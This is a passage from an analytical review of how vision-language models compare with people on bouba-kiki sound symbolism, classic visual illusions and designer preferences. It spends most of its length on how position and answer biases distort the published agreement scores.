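In their second experiment, Kouwenhoven and colleagues reversed the question and, as in the human study, asked which of two shapes fits a given word. They placed the round and jagged shapes side by side in one image and used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a model's output, in this case the similarity between the image and the word. They added up the contributions in each half of the image and counted the shape with the larger total as the model's choice.

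The researchers balanced the sides, so that the expected shape appeared on each side eight or nine times. They also checked whether the model still chose the same shape after it moved to the other side. The ResNet version did so in 77.0% of cases and the ViT version in 73.5%.

A model can be consistent across sides without agreeing with humans. If it always attended more to the round shape, it would be perfectly consistent, but right for every "bouba" and wrong for every "kiki". The ResNet version leaned this way, generally favouring the round shape for every type of word, including the real adjectives. The ViT version could distinguish the shapes when given real adjectives, but dropped to chance with invented words. Its consistency hardly changed, at 75% for the adjectives and between 72% and 74% for the invented words.

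On the classic pairs bouba–kiki and maluma–takete, neither version reliably exceeded the 25% expected by chance for matching both words. The English speakers in Ćwiek and colleagues' data did far better. This is further evidence against a human-like effect in these two models, but Grad-CAM is an indirect measure because it shows which regions affected the similarity score, and the model never chose between the shapes. The maps also tended to highlight the centres of shapes or the empty background rather than the edges, where the two shapes differ.

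The positive and negative findings are therefore compatible. CLIP's text embeddings can place "kitaki" closer to "spiky" than to "round" without making "kitaki" the best label for a jagged drawing. An AUC also detects a weak tendency across hundreds of words, while a choice test records only which label the model chooses. The studies tested different models too, since Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a version of CLIP with different training data.

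### Newer models and spoken words

Many later VLMs use the image encoder from CLIP (2021), but they combine it with a language model that may have learned its own associations, so CLIP's results may not apply to them. The evidence on these models is mixed. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) found that agreement with human labels varied between VLMs. Kras's master's thesis, *Extending Cross-Modal Association Research* (2025), found weak and inconsistent evidence of the effect in Llama 3.2 and Molmo.

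Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, got more positive results without images. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen2.5-Omni models read or heard 2,930 invented words and placed them on scales such as sharp or round. On average the models beat the baseline of 0.5 on 13 of 19 scales, and they did well on sharp versus round. The scores were macro-F1, which gives both answers equal weight, so a model that always answered "sharp" would score below 0.5 however the correct answers were distributed. A preference for one word therefore cannot explain the result alone.

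In *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (Illion, Wang and Gabora, 2026), people and models matched ten invented words to ten new images, using each image only once so that no respondent could choose a favourite image every time. People recovered about 20% of the pairings the creators had intended, ChatGPT 5.3 about 40% and Gemini 3.0 about 50%, compared with 10% by chance. The models did best on pairs they had created themselves. On pairs made by people, ChatGPT did about as well as the human participants and Gemini did better. The images were free drawings rather than controlled pairs of shapes, so the result does not establish a bouba-kiki effect. It suggests, however, that newer models can link unfamiliar words to images in ways that CLIP's failures would not predict.

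*Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models with the recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" that Ćwiek and colleagues had played to people. In one experiment, four models that accept both sound and images heard a word and chose between a round and a pointed shape. Each shape came first in half the trials. The table gives average rates over ten prompt languages. The last column, which is not in the paper, multiplies the two rates to estimate how often a model would match both words if its answers were independent.

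| Respondent | "Bouba" to round | "Kiki" to pointed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 62% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 67% | 64% | 43% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 51% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 18% | 77% | 14% |

In Tsai and colleagues' test, Qwen3-Omni chose the pointed shape on 80% of trials, whatever it heard. If they had reported only the results for "kiki", the model would have seemed to do better than people. Gemma4-E4B chose the first-listed shape every time. Because each shape was listed first about half the time, it scored about 50% on each word.

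MiniCPM-o-4.5 chose the first-listed shape on 70% of trials. This preference probably lowered its measured agreement with humans, although Tsai and colleagues say that it inflated the scores. When the correct shape comes first on half the trials, a position preference pulls scores towards 50%, so the scores would have been inflated only if unusable replies had upset that balance. The published figures imply that the model was right about 86% of the time when the correct shape came first and 46% when it came second. If it chose the first shape regardless of content on a random share of trials, it was right on about 76% of the rest.

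In another experiment, the models heard a word and answered "rounded" or "pointed" without seeing any shapes. MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" rounded 90% of the time and "kiki" rounded 84% of the time, so its "bouba" answers alone would overstate its agreement with people. Qwen3-Omni said "rounded" on 89% of trials when that option came first and on 45% when it came second. Both models had behaved differently when they chose a shape, so a bias measured in one format may not carry over to the other.

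Gemini's perfect score is higher than the human rates, so it is doubtful that the model judged the sounds as people do. Tsai and colleagues think it probably recognised the two famous words. They also had eight models rate 536 less familiar invented words for roundness and pointedness. Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39, although the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.84. Qwen3-Omni had the highest correlation, 0.47, even though it had failed to match the two famous words to their shapes.

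## Visual illusions: human-like answers and control images

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small fins, and the line whose fins open outwards looks longer to most people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle among small circles looks larger than an equal circle among large ones. The fins and surrounding circles are called inducers because they produce the effect. These figures appear all over the internet with explanations, so a model can learn which answer goes with them. If it answers "the left line looks longer" or "yes, they are equal" whenever a picture resembles a known illusion, it can match people on the classic figure without comparing the lines.

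This habit depends on the meaning of an answer, like the preference for the word "calm" in the first section. Shuffling the options therefore does not reveal it, and the evaluator has to change the picture. The table shows how five imaginary respondents would answer the question "Are the two lines equally long?" The respondents that recall facts about the illusion judge plain lines correctly.

| Respondent | Fins, equal lines (classic) | Fins, clearly unequal lines | No fins, equal lines | No fins, unequal lines |
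|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person going by appearance | no | no | yes | no |
| Accurate measurer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Recalls that the lines are equal | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recalls that the lines look unequal | no | no | yes | no |
| Always says "no" | no | no | no | no |

The altered figures in the second column identify the model that has memorized that the lines are equal, and the equal lines without fins identify the one that always answers "no". But the model that has memorized how the lines look gives the same answers as the person on all four images, so they cannot show whether a model sees the illusion or has only learned about it.

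### Originals and altered copies

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five VLMs on six illusions: Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, Ponzo, Zöllner, Poggendorff and vertical–horizontal. They used 66 original drawings, in which the compared parts were equal, parallel or aligned, and 66 altered versions, in which they were not and the difference was meant to be easy for people to notice. Each drawing came in three sizes. The correct answer to questions such as "Are the two red circles equal in size?" was always "yes" for originals and "no" for altered versions. The scores therefore measure agreement with the physical facts, and a person who fell for the illusion would lose points.

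The last column is not in the paper. It assumes that every reply was "yes" or "no".

| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on altered | Average | Said "yes" to altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17% | 5.05% | 48.61% | 94.95% |
| o3 | 91.67% | 9.09% | 50.38% | 90.91% |
| o4-mini | 90.40% | 12.12% | 51.26% | 87.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.16% | 26.52% | 49.81% | 73.48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.68% | 65.91% | 54.29% | 34.09% |
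| Mean | 78.02% | 23.74% | 50.87% | 76.26% |

GPT-4.1 was not guessing, although the mean of 50.87% is close to what guessing would produce. It answered "yes" for 92% of the originals and 95% of the altered versions, so its answers hardly depended on whether the parts were equal. Because half the images were originals, its high score on them and its low score on the altered versions averaged to about 50%. A test with only the originals would have given it a score of 92%.

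Sonnet 3.7 had the opposite pattern because it answered "no" to 57% of the originals and 66% of the altered versions. Vo and colleagues point out the reversal but do not explain it. Sonnet may have seen the originals as people do, since a person going by appearance would also say "no" to both kinds of image. It may instead have recalled that such figures look unequal, or been biased toward answering "no". The test had no images without inducers, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The nine-point difference is weak evidence that Sonnet could tell the two kinds of image apart.

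Two of the paper's statements do not match its results table. The text gives 78.02% as the share of answers that follow well-known facts but are wrong for the altered images. In the table, 78.02% is the accuracy on original images, and the share of wrong answers on altered images is 76.26%. A summary of the whole benchmark also lists 50.87% as the accuracy on altered images, but that figure is the average for original and altered images. Using the correct accuracy on altered images, 23.74%, would lower the benchmark's headline accuracy over seven tasks from 17.05% to about 13.2%.

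### The word "yes" or the belief "same"

A model that answers "yes, they are equal" for every figure may be biased toward the word "yes", or it may treat the parts as equal. To distinguish these explanations, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, also asked whether the parts were different. Dong and colleagues used the same kind of reversal to detect a preference for "No". Sun, Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 27 illusions, with altered versions and matching images without the elements that induce the illusion.

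GPT-5 gave opposite answers to the opposite questions in 92% of cases, but both answers were wrong in 31% of all cases. Those errors came from consistently misinterpreting the picture. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered both questions with the same word 47% of the time, so its score is weak evidence of how it perceived the pictures.

To compare image types, Sun and colleagues counted an image as correct only if both answers were right, as in the bouba-kiki test. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.52% and 50.66%. Both models average 48.09%, but GPT-5 almost always treated the parts as equal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well on both kinds of image.

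Recognising the illusion explains only part of GPT-5's failure. On images without inducers, it scored 96.55% when the shapes were equal but only 52.24% when they differed, so it often missed differences or called unequal shapes equal even with no illusion to recall. Adding the inducers lowered the score on unequal shapes to 4%.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5 gained 64 points on the altered figures and lost 84 on the originals. They take the gain as a sign that memory had suppressed the model's visual ability. But a model that had begun to compare the shapes should have kept most of its score on the originals. The instruction may mainly have switched the model's default answer from "same" to "different".

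The 2026 DataCV challenge used these illusions and scored entries by averaging their accuracy on the original and altered figures. Always answering "yes" therefore scores 50%, but the average can still hide a strong bias toward one answer. In a leaderboard in *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026), two entries had similar scores, 60.00% and 59.05%, but the first was right on 59% of originals and 61% of altered figures, while the second was right on 83% and 35%.

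Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) submitted a much stronger entry, *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*. Their system used Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 98.57% on original figures and 82.38% on altered ones. It first edited most of the images, for example by cutting away the surroundings or drawing reference lines, and then took the majority of five answers. This shows that a VLM can solve the task with help, but not that it sees the unedited figures accurately. Some of the remaining gap may come from the instructions, which told the model to answer "equal" for the Müller-Lyer figure unless the difference was dramatic.

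### Over-reporting illusions: the data and the explanation

In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (March 2026), Wang and Wang describe another challenge entry and characterize the tendency to say "yes" as over-reporting illusions. Their system used Gemini Flash models with image-editing tools that let them draw on the image. Without the tools, the models were nearly always right on the original figures and did far worse than chance on the altered ones, though the paper gives no exact percentages. In many cases the model drew a straight line next to a line that visibly curved away from it, and still reported that the second line was straight.

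Wang and Wang suggest that almost every illusion in the training data is genuine. Captions describe the circles as equal or the lines as straight, so the model learns to give that answer for anything that looks similar. This is plausible and fits GPT-5's results, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the training data or train a model on altered figures. It also does not account for Sonnet 3.7, which mostly answered "no". Because "yes" was always the right answer for the original figures in this challenge, their observations alone cannot show whether a model has learned that the parts are equal or is biased toward "yes".

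They argue that the models did not inherit human illusions from human writing, because people can be fooled in either direction while the models err only towards "yes". That argument works when the question is whether two parts are equal, but a model might still give human-like answers when asked how the parts look.

### What is and what appears

Early tests often left it unclear whether a question was about the facts or the appearance. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) gave models a point on a genuine illusion for either reporting what people see or saying that the figure was an illusion. He paired ten illusions with near-copies that should fool nobody, such as Müller-Lyer lines of obviously different lengths, and added simplified control images. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the illusions but also described most of the near-copies, and even some of the controls, as illusions.

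Ullman noted that a fixed answer could score perfectly or terribly under such a scheme. A model that always said the blue line was longer would get full marks on all three Müller-Lyer images, and one that always said "red" would get none.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked separately about actual and apparent features, such as which circle *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. In their altered figures, the circle that appeared bigger was actually bigger. They checked a sample of the images with 52 people and used the most common answer to each question as the human answer.

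GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. When shown altered versions of the illusions it had got right, it answered both questions correctly for only 14%, and for 81% it was right only about the appearance. In a typical error, it said that the left circle appeared bigger but that both were the same size. People got all the altered figures right. Claude 3.5 fell from 61% on the genuine illusions to 0% on the altered ones.

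The control images suggest that the two models made these errors for different reasons. When the surrounding circles or other inducers were removed, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 52% of the images that matched the altered figures, so the inducers had caused many of its mistakes. Claude 3.5 did so for 12%. Even with no illusion in the picture, it kept answering that one shape appeared larger but that the two were really the same size. The wording may have contributed, because the question about the facts included an instruction to disregard how the figure appeared, which could suggest a trick.

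### Twenty-five illusions with eight kinds of instruction

The most thorough of these tests is *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, November 2026). Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking (reasoning before answering). The "ladder" is a series of eight prompts. One states a false fact, one asks neutrally how the figure looks, one warns against being fooled and one asks for the physical truth. The other four say that the figure is an illusion, what kind it is, what it is called and, finally, what the true answer is. Every prompt except the one about physical truth asks how the figure looks. With repetitions, the models gave 460,800 answers.

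Thirteen illusions had two sides, as in "Which line looks longer?" For these, Watanabe also drew a version with the inducers reversed, so that the illusion favoured the other side. The measure D is the share of illusion answers among all answers that name a side:

D = illusion side / (illusion side + other side).

A model that always says "top" matches the illusion in one version and contradicts it in the other, so its D is 0.5. D excludes answers of "same", so it shows the direction of the answers but not how often the model reported a difference.

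The other twelve used yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. Reversing the inducers does not change the expected answer to these questions, so Watanabe compared the illusions with control images that kept the overall shape but lacked the inducing elements. The measure Δ is the share of illusion answers on the illusions minus the share on the controls, so it is zero for a model that reports a triangle in every picture.

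Some control images contained a real 10% difference, for example in length or brightness. With the neutral question, Sonnet in both settings and Haiku with thinking chose the correct side 99–100% of the time. Haiku without thinking did so 77% of the time. The models could therefore detect differences of this size in plain figures.

When asked for the physical truth, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When the prompt stated the truth and asked how the figure looked "even so", the models gave the illusion answer 71–89% of the time across the four settings. This wording encourages the model to name a side, so D is more informative than these percentages. With this prompt, D was 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking (95% interval 0.74 to 0.96), 0.77 for Haiku with thinking and 0.55 for Haiku without. The value of 0.55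 is close to what a fixed preference for one side would produce.

The 25 illusions had very different results, mainly judged on the prompt that stated the truth.

| Result | Illusions |
|---|---|
| Answers depended on the inducers in every setting except Haiku without thinking | Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, Delboeuf, simultaneous contrast, checker shadow, colour contrast, Shepard tables, Zöllner, Hering, Hermann grid, Munker-White, Ehrenstein |
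| Control images received the illusion answer about as often, or more often | Fraser spiral, Kanizsa triangle, Pinna-Brelstaff rings, Ouchi pattern |
| No reliable lean towards the illusion side in any setting | vertical–horizontal, Jastrow |
| Reliable lean only for Haiku with thinking | Ponzo |
| Control called moving, but Sonnet's stated direction followed the inducers | rotating snakes |
| Mixed or weak | Poggendorff, White's effect, café wall, neon colour spreading, scintillating grid |

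The Kanizsa figure shows why the controls matter. Its notched discs normally suggest a triangle that is not there. In the control, the notches faced outwards, yet the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases. For the rotating snakes, a still pattern that seems to turn, the models also said the control was rotating. But with the neutral question, Sonnet with thinking named the direction expected from the pattern 99% of the time when it chose a side, while Haiku chose the same direction regardless of the pattern.

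A fixed answer cannot explain the results for the twelve illusions in the first row, but knowledge about the illusions could. A model that knows that outward fins make a line look longer, and can see which line has them, would switch its answer every time the figure is reversed, even if it saw no difference in length. Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data cannot rule this out.

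A model could also have answered accurately about physical truth by learning to say "same" whenever it was asked for the truth about an illusion. Every illusion image had equal parts, and the real 10% differences appeared only in images without inducers. Altered figures like those of Sun and colleagues, with both inducers and a real difference, would test this. The study also had no human participants and took the expected answers from earlier research.

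### A less familiar illusion

Another November 2026 study, *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues), used an obscure figure to try to avoid remembered answers. The figure has a short sloping line inside a circle and a column of 11 dots to its right. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but people usually choose a lower one. None of the four VLMs tested named the illusion in 80 attempts, although the three commercial models usually recognised classic illusions.

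Five VLMs and 131 people said which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. The study combines the two answers, Q₁ and Q₂, in an index that is 0 for a correct response and 10 for the largest possible error:

index = ((Q₁ − 1) + (11 − Q₂)) / 2.

| Respondent | From the top | From the bottom | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
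| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

All five models erred in the same direction as people, which was the only direction possible because the correct dot was at the end of the column. Choosing dots at random would give an average index of 5.

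A model that favours one number would also score 5, because answering n to both questions gives an index of ((n − 1) + (11 − n)) / 2 = 5 for any n. The two Qwen models and Sonnet scored close to 5, and each gave nearly the same average number from both ends. They may have favoured numbers around 4 or 5 instead of choosing a place in the picture. The answers from Gemini and GPT-5.5 are better evidence of a visual error, because they changed with the direction of counting. Both models chose a lower place in the column than people did, and GPT-5.5 chose a much lower one.

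Watanabe and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to read the line's angle from the output of the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On images left out of its training, the probe was off by about 2 degrees on average, and a similar probe identified the dot to within about 0.6 of a position. The output therefore contained this information, but a probe does not show whether the model uses it.

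A second method estimated which digit the model would favour if its answer were read from each layer of the language part. After the unfinished sentence "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, led in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a spread of digits around 5. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right answer and then overwrites it with a human-like one. But the digit 1 also rose after "The topmost dot is the", where the slope of the line is irrelevant. Its rise may reflect the start of a count, or the word for a top dot, rather than a judgement about the line.

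Qwen's average answer came close to the top dot only when the prompt stated the correct answer. Naming the illusion, asking the model to ignore prior knowledge and trying 390 different introductions did not achieve this. A robust visual error would persist despite these changes, but so would a preference for the number 5. Watanabe and colleagues suggest placing the correct dot in the middle of the column in future tests. Errors could then fall above or below it, and the correct digit would no longer be 1.

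## Designer preferences: agreement hidden by position bias

There is no physical measure of which of two posters is better designed, so a test of design judgement can only compare a model's choices with people's. *TASTE* (May 2026) compared six VLMs with professional designers and found agreement between 51% and 54%, where chance is 50%. But four of the six models changed their choice on more than half of the pairs when the two images swapped places. On the pairs where a model kept its choice, its reported agreement with the designers was between 55% and 66%.

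### The designers and the models

Employees of two design companies, Lica World and Contra, produced the dataset. They recruited the designers through Contra's professional network and took the design briefs from Lica's collection. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in such data.

Four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each made one design, such as a flyer, a logo or an Instagram post, for every brief. Ten designers judged the results in two panels of five. One panel judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and whether the colours, layout and text followed the brief. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 briefs, and the four designs for each brief make six pairs, giving 80 × 6 × 9 = 4,320 pairs. The designers saw the two images in a pair side by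 side, without the generators' names, and clicked the one they preferred. The human reference answer is the image that most of the five preferred.

The VLMs were three sizes of Qwen3-VL (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3-27B, Kimi-VL-A3B and InternVL3.5-14B, all of which anyone can download and run. Each model read the same brief as the designers, plus a short description of the criterion, then chose between "Image A" and "Image B". It judged every pair in both orders, giving 8,640 answers per model. The first image was always labelled "A", so what *TASTE* calls position bias is what this report calls selection bias.

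### Half a point for a changed choice

A model earns one point if it picks the designers' preferred image in both orders and nothing if it picks the other image in both. If its choice changes with the order, it earns half a point.

*TASTE* credits this rule to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which counted a changed verdict as a tie. In that paper, people could also vote for a tie, and a tie matched only another tie. The five designers in *TASTE* each had to choose, so they could never tie, and every changed verdict would have scored zero under the original rule. *TASTE* gives half a point instead, which keeps the chance level at 50%.

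With half a point for each flipped pair, the overall score equals raw agreement averaged over the two orders, so the formula from the first section applies. With p for the flip rate and c for conditional agreement,

overall agreement = p/2 + (1 − p)c.

This can also be written as

overall agreement − ½ = (1 − p)(c − ½),

so whatever lead over chance a model has on its consistent pairs shrinks in proportion to their share of the test. The table applies the formula to the published figures.

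| Model | Flip rate p | Conditional agreement c | Calculated overall | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.679 | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.439 | 0.546 | 0.526 | 0.528 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.868 | 0.656 | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.525 |

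Qwen3-VL-4B beats chance by 13 points on the consistent pairs but by 3 points overall. The calculated and reported scores differ by at most 0.003 for every model except Kimi-VL, where they differ by 0.012. Kimi's reported score and flip rate imply a conditional agreement of about 0.57, not 0.656. Weighting the nine criteria equally does not explain the difference, since Kimi's per-criterion results average 0.54. At least one of Kimi's three figures is probably wrong or covers a different set of pairs.

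The same habit would have raised the score on a test whose answer key favoured slot A. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that the experts' choice was in slot A for 95.6% of the 250 pairs in their own pilot. A judge with Kimi's published figures would score about 92% on that pilot if it answered "A" whenever its choice depended on the order (0.868 × 0.956 + 0.132 × 0.656), compared with 51% in *TASTE*. Wu and colleagues have since released a tool that randomises the sides.

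### What one designer would score

The designers often disagreed with each other. They split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. *TASTE* takes as its human ceiling the average share of the panel that sided with the majority:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

It describes this as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but the calculation includes the designer's own vote in the majority. In a 3–2 split, each of the three winners helped to create the majority that they then agree with. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 by this measure. (The paper gives 0.625 for random raters, which is actually the share of 3–2 splits that coin tosses would produce.)

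Leaving out each designer's own vote changes the result for the split pairs. The three designers on the winning side now face a 2–2 tie, worth half a point, and the two on the losing side face a 3–1 majority against them. The average for a 3–2 pair is therefore 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the ceiling falls to

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Designers who voted at random would score 0.50 by this measure, as they should. The comparison is slightly different for a VLM, which is scored against the majority of all five designers, as a sixth designer from outside the panel would be. If the designers' votes on each pair are independent draws from one pool of opinion, the split figures imply that a sixth designer would score about 0.62.

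How far the models seem to fall short depends on the choice of ceiling. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best VLM, is 4 points above chance, which is about a sixth of the way to 0.741 but a third of the way to 0.62. *TASTE* also reports a score of 0.611 for a small network trained on the designers' choices, using image and text embeddings from a frozen model. The paper places this 13 points below a single designer, but it is about what an outside designer would score. The comparison with an outside designer somewhat favours the network, because it was trained on these particular designers' choices.

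The ceiling also depends on the material. Two randomly chosen designers agreed on about 58% of pairs overall, on 61% when they judged whether the requested text was correct, and on 55% for colour harmony. In the votes *TASTE* analysed on photo-style generated images from an older dataset, two people agreed about 65% of the time. In the pilot by Wu and colleagues, the experts agreed completely on the book, brand and technology pairs, and all five VLMs tested got every one of those pairs right, even with the sides randomised.

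The six models in *TASTE* are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tested newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that their scores for the look of user interfaces agreed moderately with professional designers.

### Do the more biased models see better?

In the table above, models that flip more often also tend to have higher conditional agreement (rank correlation 0.94, p = 0.005). *TASTE* concludes that position bias and perception trade off. On this view, more cautious models fall back on position A more often but show better perception when they do commit to an image. The two effects then cancel, which would explain why the overall scores are so close.

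The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from six models and depends heavily on Kimi, whose figures are inconsistent with each other. If Kimi's conditional agreement is 0.57, the correlation falls to 0.77, which is not significant at the 5% level with six models. Kimi would then be almost tied with Qwen3-VL-32B, and if a rounding difference reversed their order, the correlation would fall further, to 0.54.

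The correlation largely follows from the models' similar overall scores. Even if every model scored exactly 0.53, the formula would give a conditional agreement of 0.553 at Gemma's flip rate and 0.633 at Qwen3-VL-4B's.

A judge can also have higher conditional agreement without having better perception. If position bias works like a bonus for one slot, a strongly biased judge is consistent only on the pairs where its preference is clearest. Suppose that, without the bonus, a judge would agree with the designers on 51% of the half of pairs that it finds closest, 55% of the next quarter and 63% of the quarter with the widest differences. The table shows three versions of this judge that differ only in the size of the bonus.

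| Bonus for one slot | Pairs that flip | Conditional agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 55% | 55% |
| Moderate | closest half | 59% | 54.5% |
| Large | closest three quarters | 63% | 53.3% |

All three perceive the images equally well. Conditional agreement rises by 8 points because the bonus removes the harder pairs from the calculation, while overall agreement hardly changes. *TASTE* attributes this pattern to a trade-off.

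Other studies show that the flip rate depends on the pairs as well as on the judge. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 compared the chatbot Vicuna-13B with two others on 80 questions. It reversed its verdict on 46% of the questions when the opponent was ChatGPT and on 5% when it was the weaker Alpaca-13B. Among VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B was tested in both *TASTE* and the HPDv3 test in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. Its two accuracies on HPDv3 imply a flip rate between 35% and 66% and a conditional agreement of at least 76%. On the designers' pairs it flipped more often (68%) and agreed less on the rest (61%). The instructions differed, but the most likely reason is that the designs in each pair were harder to tell apart.

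The results for HPSv2.1, a scoring model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images, also fit the selection account. Like HPSv3, it scores each image separately, so its scores rank the two images in every pair, including the closest ones. It matched the designers on 54.3% of pairs, the highest overall score among the nine ready-made systems tested but lower than every VLM's conditional agreement. If its agreement rose to about 63% on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between its scores, selection alone would be enough to produce a figure like Qwen3-VL-4B's.

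Results for text judges also count against a general trade-off between consistency and accuracy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 matched people on 87% of 1,944 comparisons in which neither side declared a tie. GPT-3.5 and Claude gave fewer firm verdicts but were no more accurate on them. GPT-3.5 matched people on 83% of 1,567 comparisons, and Claude on 84% of 1,475. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answers that vary in how faithfully they follow instructions. Judges that flipped less tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.957 between flip rate and accuracy.

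### Tests that could separate the two explanations

The simplest test is to compare how often Kimi and Gemma agreed with the designers on the pairs where both models were consistent. Kimi was consistent on about 570 pairs and Gemma on about 2,420. If Kimi still agreed more often, it would probably be the better judge of these designs. If Gemma did as well as Kimi, the gap in the published figures came from the choice of pairs. Kimi's consistent pairs may happen to suit Kimi, so it would be worth repeating the comparison on pairs chosen independently of both models, such as those on which all five designers agreed.

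A second test lets each judge choose its own pairs but requires them all to choose the same number. *Rehearse* (2026), which has text models predict whether a change to an experiment will work, treats a verdict as an abstention if it changes with the order of the options. It calls the share of pairs with a verdict "coverage" and the accuracy on those pairs "selective accuracy". Kimi's coverage is 13% and Gemma's is 56%, so their selective accuracies are not comparable. Because the models are open, an evaluator can read the probability Gemma gives to each answer, combine the two orders to cancel its slot preference, and keep the 13% of pairs on which its preference is strongest. If Gemma matched the designers on about 65% of those pairs, nothing in the results would suggest that Kimi perceives more.

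A statistical model can also estimate bias and sensitivity together, as Liu and colleagues did for text judges. On one dataset, accounting for position moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th in sensitivity among 20 judges, because its strong bias had made it look less discerning than it was. The correction does not help every biased judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of the paired comparisons on another dataset, and its estimated sensitivity on held-out questions was zero even after the correction.

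The claim that two judges perceive equally well also needs positive evidence, since a test may find no difference only because it was small. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends using pairs built so that one option is better, and statistically testing whether the judges' sensitivities differ by less than a margin set in advance. For graphic design, an evaluator could make such pairs by misaligning the text of a finished poster by increasing amounts.

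### Why larger Qwen models flipped less but agreed no more

The three Qwen models are easier to compare because they come from one family. The flip rate fell from 77.5% for the smallest to 46.3% for the largest, while overall agreement stayed between 53.0% and 53.9%.

| Per 100 pairs | Flipped | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9 | 19.7 | 12.4 |
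| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3 | 30.4 | 23.3 |

Between the 8B and 32B models, a net total of about 22 pairs in every 100 changed from flipped to consistent, adding about 11 right choices and 11 wrong ones. A flipped pair already scored half a point, so replacing it with a consistent choice that is right half the time doesn't raise the score on average. The change from 4B to 8B was a little better, with about 57% of the extra consistent choices right.

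From the 8B to the 32B model, the average flip rate on the aesthetics panel's five criteria fell from 72% to 40%, while agreement rose only from 53.1% to 53.6%. On visual hierarchy, flips fell from 77% to 43% and agreement dropped from 50.9% to 48.2%. The flip rate stayed around 65% for colour accuracy and spatial accuracy, which concern how well a design follows the brief. Qwen3-VL-32B flipped on 46% of colour-harmony pairs and 66% of colour-accuracy pairs, which contradicts the statement in *TASTE* that abstract criteria such as colour harmony produce the most position bias in every model.

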